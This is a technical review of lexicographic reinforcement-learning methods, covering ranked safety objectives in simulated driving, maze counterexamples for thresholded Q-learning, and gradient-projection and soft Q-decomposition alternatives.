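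TLfDQN reached a good policy within about 500,000 training steps, compared with 3 million for TLDQN. Each step took longer because the program computed 32 additional targets. Li and Czarnecki give 26 minutes for TLfDQN and 14 for TLDQN "per training step", which must refer to some larger block of steps, since all the training took at most 30 hours. If the ratio of these times is right, TLfDQN's sixfold advantage in steps was about a 3.2-fold advantage in training time.

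Li and Czarnecki report no repeated training runs. The 1,000 test episodes put the collision rate of this particular TLfDQN agent between roughly 2.6% and 4.9% at 95% confidence. They don't measure how much the rate would change if training started from different random weights, and deep reinforcement learning can be quite sensitive to the starting weights. The gaps between the three agents are large, but we can't tell how much of each gap is due to chance.

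### What ranking contributed

Collisions fell from 32.9% with DQN to 10.9% with TLDQN and 3.6% with TLfDQN, a factor of three each time. TLDQN and TLfDQN rank the objectives in the same order, so the second drop isn't evidence for ranking and must come from the safety network, luck in training or the hand-tuned tolerance.

The improvement from DQN to TLDQN doesn't isolate the effect of ranking either, because several other things changed too. TLDQN had a rule against invalid lane changes and another rule that selected the final action. Neither rule has a reward, so the DQN's reward, a weighted sum of the ranked agent's rewards, didn't include them. TLDQN also had a second network for traffic rules, which had fewer inputs and therefore an easier task, and the algorithm allowed TLDQN to explore one objective at a time.

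Tuning was easier for the ranked agents too. A designer can change a tolerance after training, at least for choosing actions, but has to retrain the DQN to test new weights. Li and Czarnecki tried several sets of weights without finding a significantly better one. Their paper says that a good set exists but is hard to find, while Li's thesis says only that one might exist. Easier tuning is an advantage of the method, but it makes the comparison a weaker guide to how well a carefully tuned DQN would drive.

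The DQN had fewer collisions for a while, but videos showed that it had learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait until all the traffic had gone. Ranking safety first doesn't obviously prevent this, since LDQN also ranked safety first in the GridNav benchmark and mostly stayed near its starting square. TLDQN probably kept moving because its tolerance allowed several actions and its lowest-ranked rule favored acceleration.

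A better test of ranking would keep TLfDQN's networks and rules and replace only the filter, for instance with a weighted sum of the learned Q-values. Li and Czarnecki mention that Ngai and Yung had already combined Q-values this way for overtaking. Giving the DQN the per-vehicle architecture would also help. Without these comparisons, the experiment shows only that the whole system worked much better than one alternative. LDQN collided about as often as a random driver on the Intersection benchmark, which is another reason not to attribute most of the improvement to the filter.

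The ring-road result is also stronger evidence about the inputs than about ranking. The relations between vehicles mean much the same on a ring road as at a crossing, so the network can apply what it learned. Li and Czarnecki give ring-road figures only for TLfDQN, so we don't know whether the DQN's performance would have transferred equally well.

### The tolerance compared with one collision

Per-step losses within the tolerance can add up to $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, as we saw earlier. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the discount factor for the driving experiment. (The thesis uses 0.9 in a small theoretical example.) We can still calculate the limit for several plausible values, using the training tolerance of 0.2:

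| Discount factor | Largest safety loss allowed | Worst possible safety value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | −5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | −10 |
| 0.95 | 4 | −20 |
| 0.99 | 20 | −100 |

The penalty for a collision is 1, so the allowed loss is larger than that penalty for any discount factor above 0.8. A discount factor of 0.8 would make the agent very short-sighted, since a collision ten steps ahead would count for only about a tenth of its full penalty.

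The near-miss penalty makes losses above 1 possible, because a car could in principle receive −1 at every step. If the reward penalised only collisions, the limit would be useless in all four rows. With the near-miss penalty, the limit is always a fifth of the possible range, so it excludes some extremely reckless driving. But at $\gamma=0.99$, a car could crash on every trip and stay within the limit, even with 19 near-miss steps before each crash.

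Limiting the loss to a hundredth of a collision at $\gamma=0.99$ would require a tolerance of 0.0001, which is 2,000 times smaller than the one used in training. The limit describes the worst case, so TLfDQN's actual loss was probably much smaller, but we can't calculate how much smaller from the theory.

### Pedestrians and later studies

*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* applied the same approach to streets with pedestrians. Its agent trained in a custom urban environment in CARLA, a 3D driving simulator. The baseline was again a single-objective deep Q-network, and the paper reports that the agent with ranked objectives did better.

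This result is harder to interpret than Li and Czarnecki's. The paper doesn't give its tolerance as a fraction of the best safety value, so we can't work out how much safety the agent could give up for speed. The comparison also changes the networks along with the ranking, because a single-objective agent has no separate safety network.

The test had 100 episodes, too few to measure rare collisions well. Even if an agent completed all 100 without hitting anyone, its true collision rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 independent episodes without a collision.

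Zhang, Lin, Han and Lv published a lexicographic actor-critic for urban driving in 2023. An actor-critic has a policy network that proposes actions, so it can often handle a continuous steering angle. According to *LPPG-RL*, however, this one is limited to a discrete set of actions because it checks every candidate action for each objective, as Li and Czarnecki's agent does.

*LPPG-RL* motivates its method with a lane change in which collision avoidance ranks first, lane keeping second and speed third. Its experiments use a much simpler task, in which an agent moves around a 10 by 10 map with one rectangular obstacle and no other traffic. The agent's objectives, in order of priority, are to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle and reach a goal. Each method trained for a million steps with ten random seeds.

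This experiment is relevant to driving because it shows that ranking an objective higher doesn't ensure that an agent learns it. In the version with one goal, lexicographic PPO and another ranked method scored higher than the new method on reaching the goal but didn't learn to avoid the obstacle. The same happened with a version of the new method without its special exploration procedure. All three agents ranked avoiding the obstacle above reaching the goal. According to the paper, they concentrated on the goal early in training and got stuck with a poor policy.

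*Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) computes one gradient for efficiency and another for safety. Like ranked rewards, this gives the designer separate signals, but it doesn't by itself give safety priority.

### Why ranking safety first does not limit the collision rate

TLDQN and TLfDQN both rank safety above traffic rules and speed, yet one crashed three times as often as the other. The agent consults its safety estimates first, but those estimates can be wrong. If the safety network values a dangerous merge at −0.05 when the true value is −0.60, the merge can pass the filter and the car can take it to go faster.

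Even with perfect safety values, the filter wouldn't limit the risk of a crash, because it compares each action only with the safest one available. If the safest manoeuvre has a 30% chance of a crash, the agent accepts that risk. In heavy traffic, some collisions may be unavoidable. A fixed threshold wouldn't change this, since the agent still has to act when no action meets it.

Discounting creates another difference between safety values and crash rates. Suppose one route has a 10% chance of a crash after 5 steps and another has a 12% chance after 100 steps, with no other penalties. At $\gamma=0.99$, their safety values are about −0.095 and −0.044. Even with zero tolerance and exact values, an agent that ranks safety first chooses the second route and crashes more often.

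A positive tolerance adds risk at each decision, and Li gives an example in which the filter allows a total cost to build up in small steps but forbids the same cost in a single step. One action costs 1 and returns to the same state, a second costs 10 and ends the task, and a third ends it at no cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating the first action forever costs $1/(1-0.9)=10$, as much as taking the second once. But with a tolerance of 2, the filter removes the second action and keeps the first, because the first action's value is calculated as if the agent will take the third action next. In traffic, this would be like forbidding one very risky overtaking manoeuvre while allowing the car to follow others slightly too closely for the whole trip.

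Li's remedy is to set the tolerance to $(1-\gamma)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the total loss the designer will accept. However, this divides the allowance evenly over the trip, so a car that has driven perfectly for ten minutes can't apply the unused part to one difficult merge.

He therefore also describes an algorithm that tracks how much of the allowance remains. Suppose the allowance is 0.05, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the first decision uses 0.02. The remaining 0.03 permits an expected loss of $0.03/0.9$, or about 0.033, at the next step, because later losses count for less. The agent's choice depends on its past actions as well as the current traffic. The algorithm finds exactly the policies that stay within the allowance, but it needs the probability of every possible next state, which nobody has for real traffic. The allowance is also relative to the safest policy, so if that policy loses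 0.03 to crashes and $\delta$ is 0.01, the agent may lose 0.04.

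## Tasks on which value filtering fails, and alternative methods

In some tasks, filtering actions by their Q-values leads to a bad policy even when every value is exact. In the waiting task, for example, the agent accepted a small loss at every step and never collected its reward.

A tolerance at least limits the total loss on objective 1, but Li and Czarnecki warn that a fixed threshold does not.

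### Which objectives cause trouble

Tercan and Prabhu looked for the kinds of task on which thresholded Q-learning fails, a term they use for filters with fixed thresholds and for filters with tolerances. They classify objectives by three properties:

- A constrained objective has a level beyond which improvement no longer counts. Every objective except the last is constrained.
- An endpoint objective gives rewards only in terminal states, while a path objective gives a reward in at least one other state.
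- A terminating objective gives the agent a reason to finish, because an episode that never ends earns less than one that does.

| Constrained objective | Last objective | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Terminating | Works | Vamplew and colleagues' deep-sea treasure |
| Endpoint, non-terminating | Not specified | Works | Li and Czarnecki's car |
| Path | Not specified | Fails | Vamplew and colleagues |
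| Endpoint, terminating | Non-terminating | Fails | Tercan and Prabhu's maze |

Path objectives are difficult for value filtering because Q-values leave out past rewards, which also limits gTLO. The classification is only a rough guide, though. Li and Czarnecki's safety reward is a path objective by this definition, because it also penalises near misses, but their filter avoided the problem by using a tolerance.

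### A maze in which the agent may never arrive

The last row of the table covers the common case where the top objective is to reach a goal and the other objectives depend on the route. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, the agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid three cells wide. The goal is two cells above the start, and the cell between them is a bad tile with a penalty of 5. A move off the grid leaves the agent where it is. Objective 1 rewards only reaching the goal, and objective 2 is to avoid penalties. The desired route goes right, up, up and left, which takes four moves instead of two but avoids the bad tile.

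With a goal reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the exact values at the start are:

| Move | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.9 | −5 |
| Down (no movement) | 0.81 | 0 |
| Left or right | 0.729 | 0 |

Moving down achieves nothing, but it is still worth 0.81 on objective 1, because the agent could go up on the next move. The tolerance on objective 1 determines what happens:

| Tolerance | Moves kept at the start | Behaviour |
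|---|---|---|
| Below 0.09 | Up | Crosses the bad tile and reaches the goal |
| 0.09 to just below 0.171 | Up, down | Stays at the start forever |
| 0.171 or more | All four | Avoids the bad tile but may never reach the goal |

Moving down has a higher value than moving right on objective 1, so any tolerance that keeps the move right also keeps the move down. The two moves tie on objective 2, so the choice depends on how the agent breaks ties. An agent that breaks ties at random wanders until it finds the goal, but one that always takes the first tied action could try to move down forever. With unclipped values, a fixed threshold gives the same three outcomes.

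Tercan and Prabhu's own calculation concerns a later step, in the cell to the right of the goal. The agent should move left there, but pushing against the right-hand edge delays the reward by only one step. The tolerance must be below $1-\gamma$ to rule out that delay and at least $\gamma(1-\gamma^2)$ to allow the detour at the start. A tolerance can meet both conditions only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.62, and most agents use values much closer to 1. Even then, the problem at the start would remain, because moving down passes the filter whenever moving right does.

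A taller maze has four rows of bad tiles, and avoiding a row takes two extra moves. Tiles in the first and last rows have a penalty of 5, and tiles in the two middle rows have a penalty of 4. Tercan and Prabhu want the agent to avoid only the worse tiles. Because of discounting, a detour near the goal lowers the value by more than an early one does. With the same reward and discount factor as before, the tolerance must be at least 0.171 to allow the detour around the last row, but below 0.139 to forbid the detour around the third. A fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because a threshold low enough to allow the first detour also allows all the later ones.

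This second example is a weaker argument against ranking. An agent that takes a detour to avoid a penalty of 5 but not a penalty of 4 is trading extra moves against penalties, and a weighted sum expresses that preference directly.

Tercan and Prabhu derive these failures by algebra. They don't report how often thresholded Q-learning failed in training, and they omit it from their maze plots because, they say, it fails completely there.

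### Why the maze doesn't contradict the table theorem

Skalse and colleagues' theorem requires a tolerance smaller than the action gaps. With such a tolerance, the agent in the first maze goes straight over the bad tile. This policy is lexicographically optimal because discounting makes a goal two moves away worth more than one four moves away. Tercan and Prabhu instead want a threshold on the whole trajectory, so that the policy reaches the goal in any number of moves and, subject to that, collects the fewest penalties. They accept that their counterexamples don't affect Skalse and colleagues' method when tolerances are very small, but object that such tolerances leave no room for the user's preferences.

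Without discounting, the short and long routes would be equally good on objective 1. But the theorem then requires every policy to reach a terminal state, and an agent that keeps pushing against the edge never reaches one.

A time limit solves this if the state includes the number of moves left. Suppose each episode ends after ten moves. Without discounting, an action is worth 1 on objective 1 if the agent can still reach the goal in time and 0 if it can't. A tolerance of 0.5 removes only the moves that leave too little time to reach the goal. Objective 2 makes the agent leave the start while at least four moves remain, because after that only the route over the bad tile is short enough. If condition 5 refers to non-zero differences, this version meets all the theorem's conditions, and its lexicographic optimum is the behaviour Tercan and Prabhu wanted. However, it needs a table about ten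 times as large.

They propose a related change for path objectives, adding the remaining budget to the state. In their example, a driver has a fixed budget for tolls and wants to reach the most enjoyable destination. The only reward comes at the end. It equals the pleasure of the destination if the tolls stayed within the budget, and otherwise a negative number proportional to the overspend. Ordinary Q-learning can solve this problem.

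Their proof compares individual trips, so it doesn't cover uncertain tolls. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of reaching a destination worth 100 and a 10% chance of overspending by 1, while another is certain to stay within budget and reach a destination worth 50. If each unit of overspending lowers the score by 1, the risky plan scores 89.9 and ranks above the safe one, even though the budget was supposed to come first. With several constraints, the designer must also find out which ones a policy can satisfy together. Tercan and Prabhu point out that it is hard to tell an impossible constraint from one that the agent is slow to learn.

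They also tried to repair the filter itself. Replacing the maximum in the target with the value of the next action actually taken, as in SARSA, made the policy oscillate. They also tried using the values for objective 1 to choose among the actions left after filtering on objective 2. This does worse in the first maze, where filtering on objective 2 removes the move up. Down then has a higher value for objective 1 (0.81) than right (0.729), so the agent stays at the start.

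A third repair computes the target for objective 1 from the action selected using objective 2. This stops the agent from counting on good later actions that it never takes, but the targets can cycle. Once the agent starts pushing against the edge, the value of doing so falls until the filter removes that action, and then the value rises again. Extra slack can keep the cycle from changing the policy, but the resulting policy depends on the starting values.

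### Projecting policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods avoid the maze problem because they measure the current policy's return. A policy that stays at the start gets no reward on objective 1, so it can't reach a positive threshold. Skalse and colleagues' policy-gradient method uses this kind of constraint. Tercan and Prabhu's method changes the direction of each update instead.

Their algorithm computes one gradient per objective, which is the change in the policy's weights that would raise that objective fastest. It finds the most important objective still below its threshold and takes that objective's gradient. If the update would harm a more important objective, the algorithm replaces it with the closest direction $d$ that satisfies

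$$\frac{g_1^\top d}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}\ge\sin\Delta$$

where $g_1$ is the gradient of the more important objective and $\Delta$ is a small angle. These directions form a cone around $g_1$. With several more important objectives, the algorithm projects onto each cone in turn and stops if the result still violates one of them.

If $\Delta$ is zero, the update can be perpendicular to $g_1$, and such a step can lower $F_1$. For example, the gradient of $F_1(x,y)=-x^2-y^2$ at (1, 0) points left. A step of 0.1 straight up is perpendicular to it and lowers $F_1$ from −1 to −1.01. Tilting the step 5° to the left raises $F_1$ to about −0.993.

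Tercan and Prabhu prove that, as long as a sufficiently safe direction remains, a small enough step improves the current objective without lowering the more important ones. The proof assumes that every objective is smooth and concave in the policy's weights. Expected reward is generally not concave in the weights of a neural network, so the result doesn't cover their reinforcement-learning experiments.

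The algorithm can also run out of safe directions and stop before it reaches the optimum. A test used $F_1=-4x^2-y^2+xy$, with a threshold of −0.5, and $F_2=-(x-1)^2-(y-0.5)^2$. With the functions as printed, the best value of $F_2$ within the threshold is about −0.44. The algorithm reached −0.580, or −0.554 when it could give up some of the surplus on $F_1$.

For reinforcement learning, they combined the projection with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. A run counted as successful if its policy succeeded in at least 90% of 100 test episodes:

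| Maze task | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Avoid bad tiles first, then finish quickly | 7 of 10 |
| Reach the goal first, then avoid bad tiles | 4 of 10 |

The method can thus solve a task of the problematic kind, but it failed in most runs on a very small maze. One likely reason is noise, because the algorithm uses a single episode both to estimate the gradients and to decide which objective is below its threshold. One lucky episode can therefore make it switch objectives too early.

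Tercan and Prabhu also compared the projection method with thresholded Q-learning on fruit tree navigation, where the agent makes five left-or-right choices to reach one of 32 fruits, each with six nutritional values. Over three random seeds, the projection method found the desired fruit with a suitable $\Delta$. Thresholded Q-learning failed, as did projection with $\Delta=0$. All the constrained objectives are endpoint objectives and the last objective is terminating, so this task should be solvable according to the taxonomy. Tercan and Prabhu suggest that the larger number of objectives caused the failure.

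### LPPG-RL

*LPPG-RL*, from November 2025, also projects gradients but needs no thresholds. It computes the direction $d$ that satisfies $g_i^\top d\ge0$ for every objective and is otherwise as close as possible to the gradient of the lowest-priority objective. One pass of projections may not find this direction, because correcting the update for one objective can undo the correction for another. The method therefore uses Dykstra's algorithm, which keeps track of earlier corrections and repeats the projections until the direction converges. With three objectives, the algorithm took 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18.3 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver. With 100 objectives, the two were about equally fast.

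Always following the lowest-priority gradient could leave the higher objectives untrained. To avoid this, the method draws a number $N$ between 1 and the number of objectives at each update, ignores all lower-priority objectives, and follows objective $N$'s projected gradient. If no useful direction exists, it tries objective $N-1$. With three objectives, about a third of the updates start from objective 1 alone.

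Theorem 1 states that the method converges to a local or global lexicographic optimum. It assumes smooth objectives, critics that learn faster than the policy, and a learning rate of at most

$$\min_i\frac{2\,g_i^\top d}{L_i\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

where $L_i$ limits how sharply objective $i$ curves. This limit is often zero. If $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$, the closest allowed direction to $g_2$ is $d=(0,1)$. Then $g_1^\top d=0$, and the theorem allows no step at all. The same happens whenever a higher objective forces a correction, which is the situation the method exists to handle. Tercan and Prabhu's cone avoids this problem by keeping the angle strictly below 90°.

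A second theorem gives a lower bound on how much each objective improves per update. The bound subtracts a term proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so it can be negative and doesn't rule out a loss on the top objective.

The main experiment is the navigation task from the previous section, in which only the full method learned to avoid the obstacle. These are the average returns:

| Method | Stay on map | Avoid obstacle | Reach goal |
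|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu's projection | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Lexicographic PPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without drawing $N$ | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

A strict lexicographic ranking, however, puts the full method last, because its return on the top objective is 98 instead of 100. The paper attributes the difference to leftover exploration noise. Most people would still prefer the full method's policy, but that requires ignoring a small loss on the top objective, as a tolerance does.

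The result is less clear when the fourth objective is a second goal. Tercan and Prabhu's method also avoided the obstacle and scored 631 on the first goal, compared with 587 for LPPG-RL, a difference well within the variation between seeds. LPPG-RL did better on the second goal, scoring 459 to 246.

The paper also tests a simulated humanoid whose objectives are, in order, to stay upright, move forward and use little force. Over five seeds, ordinary PPO with a weighted sum scored 571 for staying upright and LPPG-RL scored 543, or about 114 and 109 steps per episode at 5 points per step. This gap is small relative to the variation between runs. LPPG-RL did better on the other two objectives, moving forward more (108 compared with 62) and having a lower force cost (16 compared with 27).

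### Prioritized soft Q-decomposition

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, keep the value filter and extend it to continuous actions. For each objective except the last, an indicator $c_i(s,a)$ is 1 if the action's value is within a tolerance of the best and 0 otherwise. The policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}c_i(s,a)\right)\exp Q_n(s,a)$$

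The agent never takes an action that fails any filter. It chooses among the others at random, favouring those with higher values on the last objective. If two permitted actions have values of 1 and 3, it takes them about 12% and 88% of the time. This randomness comes from soft Q-learning, which rewards an agent for varying its actions. That reward helps the agent find many acceptable actions for each objective, leaving more to choose from for the next one.

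When the action space is continuous, the agent can't list every action, so it draws candidates from the policies it learned for the higher objectives. It then discards those that fail a filter and weights the rest by their value on the last objective.

As printed, each filter compares an action with the best of all actions, including those that a higher-priority filter has removed. If only braking passes the filter for objective 1 and only accelerating passes the filter for objective 2, no action remains. Li and Czarnecki prevent this by taking the maximum over only the actions that the higher-priority filters have kept.

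The agent learns one objective at a time, in order of priority, so the filters are fixed while it learns the next objective. Rietz and colleagues prove that the values then converge to the best soft values among permitted actions, if the set of permitted actions is finite. The tolerance doesn't have to be smaller than the action gaps, because the target is the best policy within the filter, not the exact lexicographic optimum. The proof applies to exact updates, which Rietz and colleagues acknowledge are intractable in large or continuous spaces.

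They also describe their method as turning the ranked task into a single reward. This need not contradict Skalse and Abate's result that no single reward reproduces a lexicographic ranking of all policies, because the reward for a forbidden action is minus infinity and so doesn't distinguish between a slightly unsafe policy and a terrible one. The reward also depends on the learned values and the chosen tolerances.

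In the main test, an agent had to avoid an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U and then reach a goal area. Rietz and colleagues first trained a Q-function for each objective separately and combined the Q-functions without further training. The agent never hit the obstacle but sometimes got stuck inside the U, because its goal values had been learned as if it could drive through the walls, which is the error that the independent learning rule makes. Rietz and colleagues then used saved data to retrain the goal values on permitted actions only, and the agent drove around the obstacle about as well as a path planner.

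The new method was the only one that kept collisions at zero while learning to reach the goal. One alternative used the same tolerance test but penalized actions that failed it instead of removing them, and it collided. This comparison is better evidence for the filter than the driving experiments, because the two versions differ much less. The method also kept a simulated robot arm with nine-dimensional actions away from a forbidden region. An agent using the sum of the two Q-functions moved the arm through that region.

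Both tasks rank avoidance first and reaching a goal second. That order suits a filter, because an agent that avoids obstacles now can usually do so later. If reaching the goal came first, the method would have the same problem as the filter in the maze, because it still allows a small loss in each state. The designer must also set the tolerances by hand. Rietz and colleagues suggest inspecting the learned values in a few important states and choosing tolerances that exclude the unwanted actions there.

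None of these three papers compares its method with LDQN. Tercan and Prabhu's value-based baseline is thresholded Q-learning, *LPPG-RL* uses Skalse and colleagues' lexicographic PPO, and Rietz and colleagues extend standard algorithms for continuous actions. GridNav would be a useful shared test because LDQN avoided the unsafe squares there but never reached the goal. All four methods could run on GridNav, since its actions are discrete.
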